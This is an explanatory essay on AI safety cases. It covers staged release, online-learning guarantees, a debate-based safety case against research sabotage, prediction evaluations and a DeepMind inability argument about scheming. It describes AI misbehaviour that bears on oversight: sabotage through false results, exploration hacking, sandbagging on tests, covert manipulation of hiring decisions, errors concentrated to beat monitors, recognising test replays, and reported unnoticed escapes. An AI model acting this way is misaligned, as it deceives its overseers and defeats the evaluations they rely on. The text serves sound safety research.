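### Correcting the model after release

A developer can also keep testing after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI alignment, objects that researchers mostly use them to justify a finished system just before deployment. In established safety-critical industries, according to the paper, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

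AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safeguards that change as a model moves from research to release. OpenAI confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them, and adds protections against large-scale misuse and misalignment when it releases them publicly.

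Staged release replaces one large step from test to use with several smaller ones, but each step still needs support. Suppose the company first gives its assistant to 1% of users, and they have 100,000 conversations in a day without a failure. The chance that the next million conversations will also be free of failures is only 1 in 11, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The company can expect to find common problems before most users meet them, but it can't count on the early stages to reveal rare failures, or problems that appear only after the assistant becomes well known.

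A developer who keeps training the model can sometimes get a stronger guarantee, one that assumes nothing about the distribution of future inputs. Suppose the assistant has to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, and exactly one of 1,024 candidate policies always decides correctly, but nobody knows which. For each decision, the system follows the majority of the remaining candidates, then learns the right answer and discards every candidate that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, because the system followed the majority. After ten mistakes, only the correct policy can remain, so the system makes at most ten. This limit holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses.

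Guarantees in online learning, the field that studies such methods, are usually bounds on regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. For many problems, regret over T decisions grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. These guarantees hold even if D_eval doesn't resemble D_dep, or D_dep doesn't exist, because the system learns from whatever inputs arrive.

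The guarantee limits the number of mistakes, but not how bad each one is or when it happens. One of the ten mistakes could be the very first decision, and it could destroy a customer's records. The researcher Paul Christiano therefore distinguished low-stakes settings, in which a few decisions can do only a little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates this condition with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most damage any single decision can do, and the second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers retrain it. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

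If training rewards exactly the right behavior, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most on the order of ρk√T. If the training signal is imperfect and leaves an error rate of ε′, the limit becomes

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term's loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning, but the second term's stays at ρε′. If a single bad decision costs at most $100 and ε′ is 1 in 1,000, the second term allows an average loss of up to 10 cents per decision, or $1 million a day at ten million decisions a day. Some companies could accept that. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the second term would allow an average loss of $1 million per decision with the same ε′, which would make the guarantee useless.

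These guarantees also need feedback. The system with 1,024 candidates learned the right answer after each decision, but the company may never hear that its assistant gave someone subtly bad advice.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues try to solve the feedback problem with debate, in which one AI system looks for flaws in another's answers. They sketch how this would work for an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. Another copy of the agent answers the developers' questions but can't run code.

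In the version of debate they have in mind, a "prover" breaks an answer down into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns each claim a probability. A model that imitates human judges settles the debate, and training rewards the two sides accordingly. The designers want correct answers to be the winning strategy even on questions that people couldn't judge without help. The safety case then makes four claims:

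| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has nearly reached an equilibrium, where neither side could do much better with another strategy | Training has stopped producing gains, and the model isn't avoiding rewarding strategies | Nobody knows how to establish that the model isn't avoiding them |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and trials with human judges | Judges may share biases that a debater can exploit |
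| In use, the error rate stays below ε | Developers keep training the agent on the same reward | They must retrain often enough, and keep all copies up to date |
| An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | Experts work out how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | Sabotage may need fewer bad actions than the experts think |

The argument from training to deployment depends on the claim that the error rate stays below ε. Most safety cases would support such a claim with evidence that the two settings are alike. Buhl and colleagues instead continue training during deployment, where debate checks every answer and action and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. An agent that behaved well only during training would then gain little by waiting for training to end.

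But the agent can still make mistakes, so the argument also needs the claim about unacceptable outcomes. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and serious sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent would average ten bad actions per run, and if errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about 2 in 10 million. However, an agent that plans ahead could concentrate its errors in one run. One run with 100 bad actions and nine runs with none also average 1%, so the developer needs a limit on the error rate within each run. Runs must also be unable to coordinate, which is why the developers reset the data center.

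The argument fails where a few errors can cause a catastrophe, because the claim about unacceptable outcomes is then false by definition and continued training would correct the agent too late. The developer would again have to show that the agent behaves the same way in use as in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which might lower the error rate further. But they don't think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch with current techniques. The largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them.

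The sketch is still useful because it relies on a fairly precise statement about the training process and doesn't require testers to imagine every situation in advance. It also identifies work the system could safely do. Carefully confined research agents may meet the low-stakes condition, but an agent that controls a power grid clearly doesn't.

### A record of checked predictions

None of these premises says whether the developer actually understands its model. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes testing this directly with "prediction evaluations". A regulator could run one as follows:

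1. The developer submits a model along with the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests but can't run them.
4. For each one, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator runs the tests and scores the predictions.

A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably doesn't know how its test results generalize. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require stricter monitoring or block the release.

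Beating chance is a low standard, however. If the model succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. The direction of errors matters too, because underestimating a dangerous capability can do far more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will overestimate everything. Chan therefore suggests the regulator could also judge the developer's reasoning, or look for consistent overestimates across many predictions.

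Chan reasonably objects to the whole idea because the developer could spend the same effort on a wider range of tests. If the model does well on all of them, it may be safe even if some results surprised the developer. This policy is reasonable when the tests cover most of what users will do. But a wider range of tests only covers more situations, and the developer also needs to know how far to trust its judgment about the ones it hasn't tested.

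Prediction evaluations score predictions about tests, and someone who is good at predicting one test from another may still be bad at predicting real use. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are better evidence in this respect, because the company scored them against what happened after release. If 59 independent forecasts of this kind all fell within their stated ranges, the developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such forecasts miss. But forecasts for the same release aren't independent. One mismatch in OpenAI's simulation probably distorted several of them at once, so 20 forecasts for one model count as fewer than 20 independent ones.

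A record of past predictions also supports forecasts only about similar models. A developer could accurately predict how four releases behave and then build a model that can recognize a replay, and the record would not show the change.

### Taking a published safety case apart

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, offer a complete safety case with real test results. They work at Google DeepMind, and their subject is scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't endorse. They argue that current models couldn't cause severe harm this way even if they wanted to:

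1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and as much stealth as the most skilled people.
2. A model lacks one of these if it passes fewer than 9 of 11 tests of situational awareness or fewer than 4 of 5 tests of stealth.
3. The most capable models passed 3 of the 11 and 2 of the 5.
4. So these models couldn't cause severe harm by scheming in real use.

In a typical test of situational awareness, an agent needs a database tool that its settings file has disabled. Nobody mentions the file, so the agent has to work out what is wrong and change the setting. In the stealth tests, the agent has a secret task, such as making a user miss a meeting without leaving any evidence. The models tried some tests 50 times or more. The tests measure capability, because the instructions tell the model to be stealthy or break rules.

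This kind of argument avoids the overlap problem because the tests only have to be easier than real sabotage and don't have to resemble real use. A model that can't find a disabled setting presumably can't outwit a company's security team. But inferring how the model will behave in real use then depends on two other premises.

One supporting argument is an analogy with employees. Companies have usually managed to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so similar oversight should stop a model less stealthy than those people. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy could fail where models differ from humans, and one of their tests gives an example. A secretly hostile assistant tried to make people choose the worse of two job candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without arousing suspicion 43% of the time, compared with 32% for human researchers who played the same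 role. The difference was not statistically significant, but adding a delay to the model's answers lowered its success by 8 percentage points. The model's speed made it more persuasive, an advantage no employee has. The human comparisons were also small, with only five participants in two of the stealth tests.

The other premise is that the models did their best. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. To sandbag successfully, a model has to realize that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which takes some situational awareness and stealth. The low scores are therefore trustworthy if the models lack those abilities, but the scores are supposed to establish whether they do. A developer can partly avoid this circularity with outside evidence, for example by checking that scores rise steadily from much weaker models that couldn't have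 sandbagged. Sandbagging seems unlikely for the models in this study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but a low score from a much more capable model would be weaker evidence that it lacks these abilities.

The pass mark for situational awareness also assumes that someone would notice failed attempts and act on them. A model passes a test only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, so one that succeeds in one attempt out of ten counts as failing. That may be reasonable if the other nine attempts would alert someone, who would then take the model out of use, but it is much less reasonable if they would go unnoticed.

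*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support for the claim about situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, and the evidence leaned slightly against those models having situational awareness. Of all the results, however, this one depended most on how strictly they scored the studies. None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study could, because a fully realistic test would be dangerous.

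Phuong and colleagues apply their conclusion only to the models they tested and their immediate successors, and they expected models to improve at situational awareness soon. Mythos 5.2's unnoticed escapes and frequent thoughts about evaluation suggest that an argument from inability would now be much harder to make for the strongest models. Unlike many others, their case doesn't assume that anyone can read the model's reasoning, so the decline in monitorability doesn't directly weaken it.

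### What developers now assert

Buhl and colleagues report that by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Requiring it this early matters because a model can do damage during training or internal use, before any public release.

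OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence from one model may therefore not carry over to a more capable one. The premise that a model's reasoning is readable also becomes less secure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is markedly less monitorable than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind acknowledges a decline for Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网科技.

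Stating a premise can help even when nobody can prove it. If a safety case for Anthropic's hacking exercises had said that earlier tests covered settings with mixed signs of whether they were real, reviewers would at least have known to check that premise.
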